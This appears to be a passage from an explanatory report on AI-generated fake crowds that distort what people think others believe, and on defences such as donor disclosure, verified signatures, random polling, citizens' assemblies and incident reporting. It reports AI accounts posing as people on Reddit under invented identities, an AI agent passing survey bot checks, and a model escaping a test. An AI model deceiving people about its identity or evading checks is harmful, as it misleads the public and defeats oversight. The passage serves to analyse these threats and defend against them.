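Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants what they thought of a policy, but not what they believed other people thought. Someone can change beliefs about what other people think without winning a long argument. Suppose 200 engineers discuss safety testing in an online forum, and 160 of them want more of it. An operator then adds 300 AI accounts that all oppose more testing. Support appears to fall from 80 percent to 32 percent, although no engineer has changed her mind. Supporters might then keep quiet because they think they are outnumbered.

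In 2017, one student could already generate millions of comments. AI makes it easier to vary them. Investigators can spot a million copies of the same paragraph, but 300 accounts that each have a job, a writing style and a history of unrelated posts are much harder to find. Daniel Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues have warned that swarms of such accounts could create an apparent consensus. Their warning is a prediction based on what the technology can do, not on a swarm that has succeeded.

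The nearest real test of a simulated majority was unauthorised. In 2025 the moderators of ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had run AI accounts there for months under invented identities, apparently without other users noticing. So AI accounts can pass as people in a real forum, but these accounts tried to persuade people one at a time rather than simulate a majority. In actual use, the fake victims of a ChatGPT leak came closer to a simulated crowd, and they had no visible effect.

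### Farrell and Schneier's three defences

After describing attacks on common knowledge, Farrell and Schneier made three recommendations for democracies, one of which is to strengthen public confidence in the institutions people rely on to learn what others have decided. For AI, this would mean independent evaluators whose methods and reports anyone can examine. Such evaluators could repair second-order beliefs, because Alder would trust their verdict on Birch and know that Birch had seen their verdict on Alder. Nobody has tested this for AI. Strengthening confidence in institutions needn't restrict speech, unless officials try to protect an institution by silencing people who have good reason to criticise it.

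Another recommendation is to make it harder for foreign groups to work with domestic ones, partly through transparency about political money. This could expose a Chinese agency that secretly paid an American campaigner. It would not have stopped the operations that OpenAI found, because the operators used fake American personas. Applied carelessly, it could also burden groups like Alliance for a Better Utah, which would have to keep proving that they had not taken Chinese money.

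Farrell and Schneier also want democracies to treat attacks by insiders as seriously as attacks by foreigners. The AI cases support this, since the American influencers had millions of followers and the Chinese accounts had few or none. But this proposal is the most dangerous of the three for free speech. OpenAI could ban the Chinese accounts without putting any American's rights at risk, but a government that decided which Americans were attacking shared expectations could well target its critics first. Requiring everyone to disclose payments, whatever their message, avoids most of that danger.

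### Disclosing who pays

Donor disclosure has had at least one visible effect. Greg Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future in 2026 and planned to give the same again. After the Bores race, OpenAI's employees objected strongly and he withdrew the second gift, NDTV Profit reports. They could object because super PACs have to name their donors. Nobody can put the same pressure on the secret donors behind Build American AI or Public First Action.

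Disclosure rules are also easy to break. NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) reports a sting in which 35 percent of TikTok influencers agreed to promote election candidates without revealing the payment.

If readers learn that one sponsor paid for 80 posts, they can treat the posts as evidence of one sponsor's opinion rather than 80 people's. Knowing about the sponsor removes a misleading clue about what others think but doesn't reveal what they really think, so it only partly corrects second-order beliefs.

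Requiring groups to name their donors reduces those donors' privacy. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list, because exposed members had faced reprisals. A disclosure rule that applied only to large gifts would have revealed Brockman's $25 million while protecting an AI engineer who gave $50 to a group her employer dislikes.

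### Checking signatures

The Federal Communications Commission could have emailed each commenter and counted only those who confirmed. This would have caught many of the fake comments submitted under real people's names, though someone determined could still create email addresses for fake commenters. A stricter check, such as requiring an identity document, would stop more fakes but also discourage people who don't want the government to have a record of their opinions.

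If AI company employees signed a letter, a trusted outsider could verify each signer's job and publish only the number of signers from each company. Engineers would learn how many colleagues had signed, but not which ones. This would directly correct mistaken beliefs about what colleagues think, though it could expose the signers if the list leaked. An unverified anonymous letter is safer for signers, but anybody could have signed it.

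Verification would not have helped with Build American AI's list, because the people on it are probably real. Verification can confirm that someone signed, but not how much they care or how many people chose not to sign.

### Asking a random sample

The most direct remedy is to poll people on both what they want and what they think others want. Comparing the answers shows how wrong people are about each other, and publishing the result corrects the mistake. Participants in the future-generations experiment mostly believed such a correction, but there is little evidence that corrections change what people do.

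A random sample also protects against fake crowds, because the pollster chooses whom to ask. Someone who floods a forum with a thousand invented accounts cannot add them to a sample drawn from postal addresses. Online panels that anyone can join are less safe. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed in 2025 that an AI agent could answer online surveys and pass almost all the standard checks for bots.

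Polls intrude little on privacy if the pollster keeps the answers anonymous, and they don't restrict free speech. Their main weakness is that the wording can change the result, as it did in the AI Policy Institute's questions about a ban. Publishing every question and result would make it harder for a campaigner to quote only the convenient figure.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen at random, usually balanced by age, sex and region, who hear evidence and recommend a policy. In 2017, 64 percent of the members of Ireland's assembly supported legal abortion without restriction as to reason. Many politicians thought this went further than voters would accept, but in 2018, 66 percent of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. The assembly gave politicians evidence that the public might support a change they had been afraid to propose. We can't tell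 from this one case whether the assembly caused the result, since public opinion had been moving that way for years.

An assembly on AI could show legislators which safety measures people accept after hearing their drawbacks, which most polls don't test. It would be less useful for showing current public opinion, because members' views may change as they learn. It also gives considerable power to whoever picks the expert speakers. Members give up some privacy, and lobbyists could try to reach them, so organisers may have to keep their names secret until the assembly ends.

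### Publishing incidents

When a company reports that its model has escaped a test or that someone has misused it, the report mainly corrects factual beliefs. It can also change what rivals expect of each other, as OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face did. A rule requiring every developer to report the same kinds of incident would work better than voluntary reports, which let companies choose what to leave out.

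Producing such reports can reduce users' privacy. To describe the Chinese operations, OpenAI examined what users had asked ChatGPT and the work reports they had uploaded. Few people will object to monitoring a covert operation, but the same monitoring could expose a journalist or a dissident.

A report about fake accounts can also make people distrust real ones. People who hear only that Chinese accounts were criticising data centres may decide that the opposition comes from China. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of such operations, tried to prevent this when he presented the findings. He told reporters that the debate began before the operation, and that OpenAI had seen no sign of the operation succeeding.
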